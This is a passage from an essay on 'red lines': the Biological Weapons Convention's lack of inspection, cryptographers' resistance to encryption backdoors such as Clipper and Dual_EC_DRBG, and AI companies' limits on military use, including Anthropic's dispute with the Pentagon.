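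Western governments learned about Biopreparat from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its size and aims. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and got limited visits to four sites in January 1991. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it and that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme. He ordered the programme to stop. Russia then agreed to let American and British teams visit its laboratories, but it never opened the main military ones, and the agreement lapsed in the mid-1990s.

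### What Soviet leaders believed about the Americans

Alibek wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues believed the American renunciation was a lie. Their suspicion had some basis. Fort Detrick was still doing defensive work, some of it secret, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had kept a small stock of toxins against Nixon's order.

American intelligence may have deliberately encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons. From the 1960s the FBI and the army used a double agent, Sergeant Joseph Cassidy, to pass the Soviets false information about nerve gas, apparently to lead their chemists into fruitless research. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that a similar operation had passed Moscow false reports of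 a continuing biological programme.

How much the deception mattered is uncertain. No Soviet document made public so far shows that it led to Biopreparat, and Ovchinnikov's campaign and the military's interests would explain the decision without it. The belief that the United States was still making biological weapons was also convenient for Soviet officials. In December 1991 Alibek toured the former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States really had stopped. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report accusing it of violations.

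Nevertheless, the episode shows that leaving out inspection had a drawback the treaty's negotiators seem to have missed. They accepted the risk that a country might cheat without being caught. But without inspectors, the United States also had no convincing way to prove to a suspicious official in Moscow that its renunciation was real.

### A treaty without inspectors

The wording of the Convention has not changed since 1972, and close to 190 states have joined. No government is known to have made a large biological attack in that time, though this may have little to do with the Convention, since biological weapons are poorly suited to most wars. Compliance has been mixed. The United States kept its promise except for the CIA's toxins and some secret defence projects, which several arms control experts considered breaches when *The New York Times* revealed them in 2001.

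American compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because Nixon had stopped the programme more than two years before he signed. It is better evidence for the way he stopped it, which did not depend on Soviet behaviour. When Pasechnik and Alibek revealed that the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons all along, the United States spent more on defence but didn't restart its weapons programme. The argument that a rival would build the weapons anyway was correct about the Soviet Union, but it still gave the United States no good reason to do the same.

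The treaty did have some effect on the Soviet side. It forced the government to pay for an elaborate disguise for its weapons programme, and Pasechnik's information mattered because the treaty had banned what he described.

Inspection can work, but it takes great persistence. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had powers in Iraq that no ordinary treaty grants, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. From 1995 a group of the Convention's parties negotiated a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections had some merit, because small quantities of a microbe are easy to destroy before a visit and companies guard their strains. The draft's rejection left the Convention without any verification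 system.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025), and its mandate includes “possible legally-binding measures” (UN, 2026). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system.

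The talks have moved slowly since. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), so the delegates met again in February. On the fourth day of that session, the Russian delegation suggested that the delegates were only giving the text a "first reading", which the visibly frustrated chair rejected (CBW Events, *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice*, 2026). The session closed the next day with modest progress and another procedural report, with delegates still discussing paragraphs of the text more than fifty years after the treaty was signed. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can delay agreement.

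### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal issued in September 2025, cites the Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both Cold War agreements, as proof that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust. It calls for an agreement on AI by the end of 2026, with “robust enforcement mechanisms”.

The Convention shows that hostile governments can agree on a text, but it is poor evidence that they will keep to it, because the Soviet Union, one of the two main parties, was planning its largest breach at about the time it signed. When the organisers posted the call online, a reader pointed to the Convention's lack of verification and the Soviet violations. An organiser replied that they knew of the problem and had mentioned enforcement and verification for that reason, and offered to see whether the campaign's FAQ could include a caveat.

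By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, still cited the Biological Weapons Convention without mentioning Soviet cheating. It had added a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But a state may not declare everything it has. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the stocks it admitted to, and used chemical weapons again afterwards. Even so, inspectors established much of what happened in Syria, which nobody could do at Sverdlovsk.

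Most of the conditions that let Nixon renounce biological weapons are absent for AI. He gave up a weapon that his generals could hardly use and that poorer countries could copy, whereas the American and Chinese governments expect AI to make them richer and stronger. His reasoning fits some of the campaign's suggested red lines better than others. Both governments would lose if AI systems helped small groups make weapons of mass destruction, so a ban on such systems would protect them, as giving up biological weapons protected the United States. A ban on AI that improves itself without human authorisation would be harder to agree on, because a government might expect such AI to win it the race.

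The campaign set a fairly low bar for success by its deadline. A UN resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations could count, as could a joint statement in which willing ministers launched treaty talks. By 5 December 2026, governments had made several declarations about AI, but none of the main ones met that standard.

| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
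| 21 September | Leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and for UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification | Specific prohibitions; the United States and China |
| 26 September | The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue due by November | Limits on development or use |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Shared risk limits; the United States and China |
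| 20 November | A conference in Geneva failed to agree a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons | A start to negotiations |
| 23 November | The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year | Any commitment by the states |

The September appeal, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came closest to what the campaign wanted. It proposes an institution that could also set standards and convene states “when capability thresholds are crossed”. Such an institution would supply what the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, but the leaders asked UN members only to “explore” the idea.

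The United States opposed anything stronger. Trump told the General Assembly that week that his country “totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme” to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift “toward global governance”, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Within days the United States agreed with China to set up the incident channel, as Wu reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a government can oppose limits on its own AI and still want a warning when a rival's AI goes wrong.

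The signers of the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that started the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacked effective enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta did not sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic did, adding a public promise to the policies they write themselves.

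Autonomous weapons were the best test of the claim that states can agree, since they are among the campaign's examples and diplomats have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade. On 20 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Three days later, at the close of a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked for his framework and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, but his timetable runs to November 2027, almost a year past the campaign's deadline.

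## Red lines built into technology: encryption without backdoors

A government can break a treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Cryptographers have tried to make their own red line harder to break by building it into products. Since the early 1990s, most have opposed backdoors in encryption that the public uses, and some have designed messaging systems whose operators can't read the messages. Governments have openly demanded access about once a decade and mostly failed to get it, but an intelligence agency appears to have gained access secretly at least once.

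### Who holds the keys

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben the word NOON through a messaging company. Encryption scrambles the word with a key, and only someone with the key can unscramble it. Ana and Ben have never met, so their phones have to agree on a key over the company's servers. They can do this with the method Diffie and Hellman published in 1976.

The phones start with two public numbers, 5 and 23. Ana's phone picks a secret number, 3, works out 5³, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 10. Ben's phone picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends Ana the remainder, 17. Ana's phone then raises 17 to the power 3, Ben's raises 10 to the power 7, and both divide by 23 and get the remainder 14, which is their key. If they use it to move each letter 14 places along the alphabet, NOON becomes BCCB, and Ben's phone moves the letters back.

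The company has carried 10, 17 and BCCB, but it never had 3, 7 or 14. With numbers this small, it could find the numbers it never had by trial and error. Real systems use far larger numbers and better ciphers, so their safety depends on mathematics. That mathematics can fail whatever a company promises, as the weaknesses announced in December 2026 show.

| Arrangement | Who can unlock the message | What the company can give the police |
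|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the keys | Ana, Ben and the company | The message |
| Key escrow | Ana, Ben and whoever stores the spare key | Scrambled text, which the police unlock with the spare key |
| End-to-end encryption | Ana and Ben | Scrambled text and any records it keeps |

In 2016, an American grand jury demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal, which could supply only the dates the user opened the account and last connected.

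A company that offers end-to-end encryption could still gain access to its users' messages. Ana's phone relies on the company to pass on Ben's public key, the number used to encrypt messages to him. The company could substitute its own key and read everything, unless Ana and Ben compared codes and noticed the switch. In 2018, two officials of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that companies could silently add the police to a conversation as an extra participant. A government can therefore still order a company to redesign its product to give the police access.

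A company that holds its users' encryption keys can quickly obey an order to decrypt their data without them finding out, but a company without the keys has to write new software and send it to users' phones. That gives engineers who object a chance to refuse and outside researchers a chance to notice the change. OpenAI has made the related claim that keeping its models in the cloud helps it enforce its limits in its work for the Pentagon.

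### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, after the NSA's attempt to review academic papers had faded, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip would have its own key, with half stored at each of two federal agencies. With every call, the chip would also send that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could get both halves of the chip's key and use it to decrypt the call's key, and then the call.

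Using Clipper was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip standard. About forty cryptographers and other specialists asked President Clinton to withdraw it, and more than 40,000 people signed an online petition. RSA Data Security, the leading seller of encryption software, printed posters that read "Sink Clipper!"

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test the block of data that held the key for the police. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds on Blaze's test card, and finding a block that passed took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then go through, but the police could not get the key from the block.

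Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but a longer checksum could have fixed the fault, and few people would wait 42 minutes to make a call. An NSA official replied that anyone who wanted to evade the police would choose something simpler. He was right, because a criminal could just encrypt the call with another program first, and that was a better argument against Clipper than the fault Blaze had found. Few customers wanted a phone to which the US government held a spare key, and the government bought most of those sold. The government gave up on the chip within about three years.

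Export rules were more effective. For much of the 1990s American companies could normally export software only with 40-bit keys, and in January 1997 a graduate student broke one in three and a half hours. The government offered to relax the limit for companies that promised to build in key recovery, a form of escrow. It largely dropped the controls in January 2000, after software firms had complained for years that they were losing foreign customers.

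### The expert reports and the internet standards

Eleven specialists, including Blaze and Diffie, examined the government's plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). The police wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user knowing. To provide this worldwide, thousands of organisations would have to store keys and answer requests from many thousands of police forces and agencies. A thief or a bribed clerk at any of these organisations could expose users' secrets. The specialists said such a system would be less secure and more expensive, and that nobody knew how to run one on that scale, though they didn't call it impossible.

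Most of them returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after the FBI's director had renewed the demand for "exceptional access", meaning a way in for investigators. By then, good messaging systems changed their keys constantly and deleted the old ones, so that someone who stole a phone's current key couldn't read last year's messages. Exceptional access would require companies to keep those old keys. In the report, they also asked which governments would get access, since a company that had given it to the US government would struggle to refuse the Chinese government.

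Events have supported the warning about theft. In 2004 and 2005 intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies, in some cases reaching the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

The reports are weaker on how large the added risk would be. Apple has for years protected the key it uses to approve software updates, which a thief could use to attack every iPhone. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed that manufacturers could guard a key for unlocking phones in the same way. Cryptographers replied that employees seldom need to use an update key, whereas police requests would require the unlocking key every day. That is a good reply, but it concerns the degree of risk, which neither report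 tried to quantify.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the mostly volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the cryptographers' position in a series of numbered documents (RFCs). RFC 1984 (1996) opposed key escrow and limits on key length. In RFC 2804 (2000), the IETF declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards, though it took no moral position on wiretapping. RFC 7258 (2014) classed mass surveillance as an attack that designers should work against.

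The IETF has kept to this wording, and in 2015 it raised the status of RFC 1984 without changing the text. But the IETF has no power over what companies add to their own equipment. Cisco, which makes much of the internet's hardware, published its design for lawful interception in 2004.

### After 11 September 2001

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for the makers of encryption products to give the government access to encrypted data. This was the moment when wartime pressure was most likely to break the cryptographers' red line. But Gregg dropped the idea within weeks, and the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers that October, contained no such requirement. Investigators had no good evidence that the hijackers had depended on encryption, and banks and online shops needed it by then. The NSA had meanwhile found a way to weaken encryption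 without asking Congress.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so encryption products use a random number generator to make them. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved four generators. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others.

It uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which a computer can easily multiply a point by a number but can't feasibly work backwards to find the number. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It outputs most of the digits that describe the point *sQ*, and takes its next secret from the point *sP*. An outsider who sees the output can't find *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the output point by *d*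 gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret, and with it all the later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits each time, so the attacker has at most 65,536 possibilities to check.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They said they were not accusing anyone of planting a backdoor. NIST kept the generator in its standard, and many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use something so slow and suspicious. But RSA Security, the renamed company behind the "Sink Clipper!" posters, had already made the generator the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products.

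In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describing an NSA programme that spent about $250 million a year, partly on influencing the design of commercial products. The newspapers linked the programme to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and RSA gave its customers the same advice. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products or knowing of a flaw. NIST later removed the generator from the standard. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence that the NSA had it is strong but circumstantial.

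Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used the generator with a *Q* of its own. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced that *Q* with another, probably to read the encrypted traffic of Juniper's customers. The company didn't announce the discovery until December 2015. This is the best evidence for the cryptographers' claim that outsiders can take over a backdoor, because the intruders apparently did so just by replacing *Q*.

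Clipper depended on people choosing to buy it, and buyers knew that the government would hold a copy of the keys. To spread Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA needed only a standards agency that relied on its expertise and a supplier whose customers rarely changed the default. When a government openly demands a backdoor, engineers can refuse to build it and competitors can advertise products without one. Customers don't leave over a backdoor they don't know about, and most of the engineers who install it don't know that they are crossing a red line. A hidden backdoor is also harder for critics to prove. Shumow and Ferguson could prove that Dual_EC_DRBG might contain one, but not that anyone held the key to it.

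The CIA and West German intelligence had exploited the same ignorance for decades. From 1970 they secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and many of those machines were rigged. The cryptographers' red line against backdoors therefore holds in practice only for products that outsiders can inspect.

### Apple and the FBI

Snowden's disclosures also made encryption a selling point. Apple announced in 2014 that it could no longer extract data from locked iPhones running its latest software, and by April 2016 WhatsApp had given about a billion users end-to-end encryption.

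In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that the husband had used for work. In February 2016 a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. A computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. Apple admitted it could write the software and estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the law didn't allow a court to order this, and that other prosecutors and governments would soon ask for the same thing. Because of the phone's design, the FBI had to ask Apple to write new software instead of handing over a file, and Apple could fight that request in public.

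No appeals court settled the question, because in March the FBI paid an outside firm to break into the phone and dropped the case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not fully explored other ways to get into the phone before the government went to court.

Apple was less firm about a protection it had not yet built. Reuters reported in 2020 that about two years earlier Apple had abandoned a plan to encrypt iCloud backups end to end, after the FBI complained. Reuters couldn't establish that the complaint was the reason. A company can drop an unreleased feature without customers noticing. Apple introduced end-to-end encryption for backups in December 2022, as Advanced Data Protection (ADP).

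### The British order to Apple

ADP keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys to backups, photos and notes in its data centres. In January 2025 the British Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly reported that a court document described the order as covering all the data that Apple's customers stored on iCloud. However, the document rested on “assumed facts”, which the court uses for argument without deciding whether they are true.

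The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February, and two weeks later Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. Apple said it had never built “a backdoor or master key” and never would. iMessage and FaceTime stayed end-to-end encrypted, but British customers lost that option for ten kinds of data, including backups. Apple said it couldn't turn ADP off for existing users, who would have to do so themselves. In November 2026 it still hadn't set a deadline for them to do so, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

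Apple has not changed the wording of its promise and, as far as anyone knows, has not broken it. It gave British customers a weaker product to avoid weakening the product for users elsewhere. But the British government got much of what it wanted, because Apple can still open new British users' backups when the law requires. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple seems in effect to have complied by withdrawing the feature.

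The American government then intervened on Apple's behalf. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. That October the Financial Times reported a second order, which Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes as aimed at British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought another in July 2026.

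On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that merely confirming the order's existence would damage national security. They have not yet considered whether the order is lawful. Apple questions whether the government can use its powers to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The parties expect a hearing on the main issues in the first half of 2027.

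### Signal's promise to leave

Signal, which is run by a non-profit, promises to leave a country rather than weaken its encryption there. In 2023 it said it would leave Britain if the Online Safety Act forced it to scan messages. The government responded that it would not use that power until scanning was technically feasible, but Parliament kept the power in the law.

Canada may be a harder test. In October 2026 the Senate was considering Bill C-22, which would increase police access to data held by companies such as Signal. Riehl's (2026) *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won’t comply* reported that Udbhav Tiwari, a Signal vice-president, said the service would not change its products to comply. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal* notes that the company kept this position even after the bill's requirements on metadata, the records of who contacts whom and when,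 became milder.

Tiwari also said that Signal has never deliberately cut off a country. It has refused orders from countries such as Russia and China, and their governments have told internet providers to restrict the app. Signal has no shareholders to object if it leaves Canada, so its threat to leave is more believable than the same threat would be from Apple. If it left, Canadians who rely on the app would suffer most of the harm.

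### Scanning in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Parliament and several governments resisted. In July 2026 the EU adopted temporary rules that let companies scan messages voluntarily until 2028 but exempt end-to-end encrypted services, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). By late November negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent rules too. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), France's representative called this a concession to Parliament.

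The concession may not last. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the member governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. According to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had by then signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December.

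The German Bar Association fears that the change would permit client-side scanning, in which Ana's phone would check a picture against a list of forbidden images before encrypting it. Only Ana and Ben would hold the keys, so the company could truthfully say that its encryption was intact, much as German defenders of the attack at Ypres could say that the chlorine had not come from shells. Apple announced such a scheme for photos in 2021 but abandoned it in 2022, after researchers objected that governments would press the company to add other material to the list.

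### The governments' case and the reply

Governments object that encryption puts some data beyond the reach of any warrant. A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that “the online world is no different”. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not company boards, should make decisions about public safety. The objection is serious because when Apple changed a product, it also changed what British courts could obtain, and nobody had voted on that.

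Investigators do lose evidence to encryption. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. In 2024, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material recorded millions fewer incidents from the company, a fall it attributed partly to encryption.

Cryptographers reply that a backdoor, unlike a warrant to search one house, weakens security for every user. They add that criminals would move to other software, and a 2016 survey led by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier found 865 encryption products, about two thirds of them from outside the United States. The GCHQ officials of 2018 doubted that criminals would simply switch, and they were probably right about careless ones, who use whatever app their friends use.

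Police can also break into a suspect's phone, as the FBI eventually did. Each phone takes separate effort, so this is hard to turn into mass surveillance, but it costs more than many local forces can afford and depends on flaws that manufacturers try to fix. The cryptographers have good evidence that backdoors are dangerous, but they have no special authority on whether that danger outweighs the benefit of solving more crimes, which is a political judgement.

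### How much the design explains

Cryptographers had the mathematics they needed throughout the 1990s, but export controls kept strong encryption out of many products for years. Customers mattered more than mathematics in defeating Clipper and ending those controls. China's government is willing to do without a foreign company's product, and Chinese law requires internet companies to help the authorities with decryption. Because Apple wants to sell phones there, it has a Chinese company run its iCloud service in China and stores customers' data inside the country.

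States also need strong encryption themselves. In 2003 the NSA approved a public cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, for top secret information. After the Chinese intrusions of 2024, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. Rivalry gave governments a reason to keep this red line, because foreign spies might get in through a backdoor. When Washington pressed London over Apple, it also had American companies and citizens to protect.

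Design seems to have determined where these disputes took place more than who won them. Because of it, the FBI had to go to open court, and customers in Britain could see that a feature had been withdrawn. The winners usually also had paying customers or a powerful government on their side. Signal has less of either than Apple, so if Canada passes and enforces its bill, the result will be better evidence of what design can achieve without that support.

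## AI companies' limits on military use

AI companies that sell to armed forces have mostly set their red lines through promises on a website or clauses in a contract. They have seldom made it impossible for themselves to cross those lines, as a messaging company does when it holds no keys and so can't hand over its users' messages. Several of the limits didn't last. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Anthropic kept two limits on what the US military could do with its AI model, Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then blacklisted the company.

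### Who can change a limit

| Kind of limit | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published principle | Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons | The company, at any time |
| Usage restriction (a supplier's rule about what customers may do with its product) | OpenAI's rule, until 2024, against military use | The company, unless a contract fixes the wording |
| Contract term | A clause barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans | The company and the customer together |
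| Technical safeguard | A filter that blocks forbidden requests | Whoever runs the model |

Anyone can read a published principle, so staff and reporters notice when a company drops it, but customers and citizens normally can't sue over it. A contract binds both sides, but outsiders can rarely read it, and a large customer can refuse to renew it without better terms. A company's control over technical safeguards depends on where the model runs. It can quickly adjust a filter on its own servers, but once it has handed over a copy of the model for a closed military network, it may not know how the customer is using the model.

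### Google's weapons pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone footage than its analysts could watch. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), Google's job was to identify and classify objects in images with machine learning. Most of Google's staff learned of the contract in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse the next year, and soon afterwards it published a set of AI principles.

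Google's principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google also said in them that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. After Google's staff ended the company's part in Maven, the Pentagon had other contractors, including Palantir, continue the project, and it became one of the Pentagon's main systems for finding targets.

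Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. This is the rival argument, but it supports the change only weakly, because other American companies were already willing to make AI for weapons and the old pledge had let Google sell the military almost everything else. Google also had a commercial reason to drop the pledge, since the Pentagon's AI contracts were growing.

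DeepMind's founders had reportedly tried to prevent this by making it a condition of the company's 2014 sale to Google that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Google never published such a term, and after the sale the founders could no longer use refusal to sell as leverage. DeepMind now develops Gemini, the model that Google offers to governments. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but Google did not.

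In April 2026 about 600 Google employees signed a letter objecting to classified military work, and Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon the next day. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of seven companies whose AI it would put on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026).

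The 2018 protest was far larger, with signers making up nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company. The 600 made up about 0.3% of a workforce that had since more than doubled. Protesting had also become riskier, because Google had cut thousands of jobs and in 2024 had fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. Management had more to lose by giving in. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, but a contract Google signed in 2025 was worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon had just punished a supplier for refusing its terms. Future protests may be even harder to organise, since few employees can see what happens on a classified network.

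Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, so it may still turn down some weapons work, but it no longer has a published rule showing what it will refuse.

### OpenAI's ban and the contracts of 2025

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade using its models for “military and warfare”. That month the company rewrote the page, and a reporter noticed that the phrase was gone. The policy still banned using the models to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. It could change the policy and take on such work without anyone else's consent, and by the end of the year it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

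In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to address “critical national security challenges” (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the signed terms by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and published its findings in September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes terms that are blunter than the announcement. In them, the four companies agree to build prototypes to “improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making”, for purposes that include “warfighting”.

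The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future AI models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest because the companies would be judging their own products (AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

None of this wording clearly contradicts the companies' public statements at the time. It might not even have broken Google's 2018 pledge, since helping officers make decisions isn't the same as building a weapon, though the people who signed the Maven letter would hardly have agreed. But the documents are heavily redacted, and the only contract they include for work on classified networks is OpenAI's. The Intercept is still waiting for the others, so outsiders can't yet compare Google's classified agreement with its public statements.

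### Anthropic's two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts, and most of what is known about the negotiations, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed.

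In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on Claude with a clause allowing the government "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass surveillance partly because he considers the law out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale human analysts could never manage. A clause permitting any lawful use would allow this.

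Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and wrote that even fully autonomous ones “may prove critical for our national defense”, but he argued that today's AI is too unreliable to power them and that proper oversight doesn't exist. Anthropic could therefore drop this refusal without contradicting itself once the models improve, whereas better models would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

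Amodei didn't reject the argument from rivalry in general. He began with the need to defeat "autocratic adversaries" and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In the same month, the company dropped one of its own safety commitments, a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days before the statement. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep Claude out of the military's systems, unless it accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed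 out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, “I think we are very close here.”

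### The clauses OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against automated high-stakes decisions, and it published some of the contract. Comparing the stated red lines with the clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives this:

| Red line as OpenAI states it | What the published clauses forbid |
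|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that the same rules reserve for a human |
| No mass domestic surveillance | At first, “unconstrained monitoring” of Americans' private information; from 2 March, intentional surveillance of Americans |

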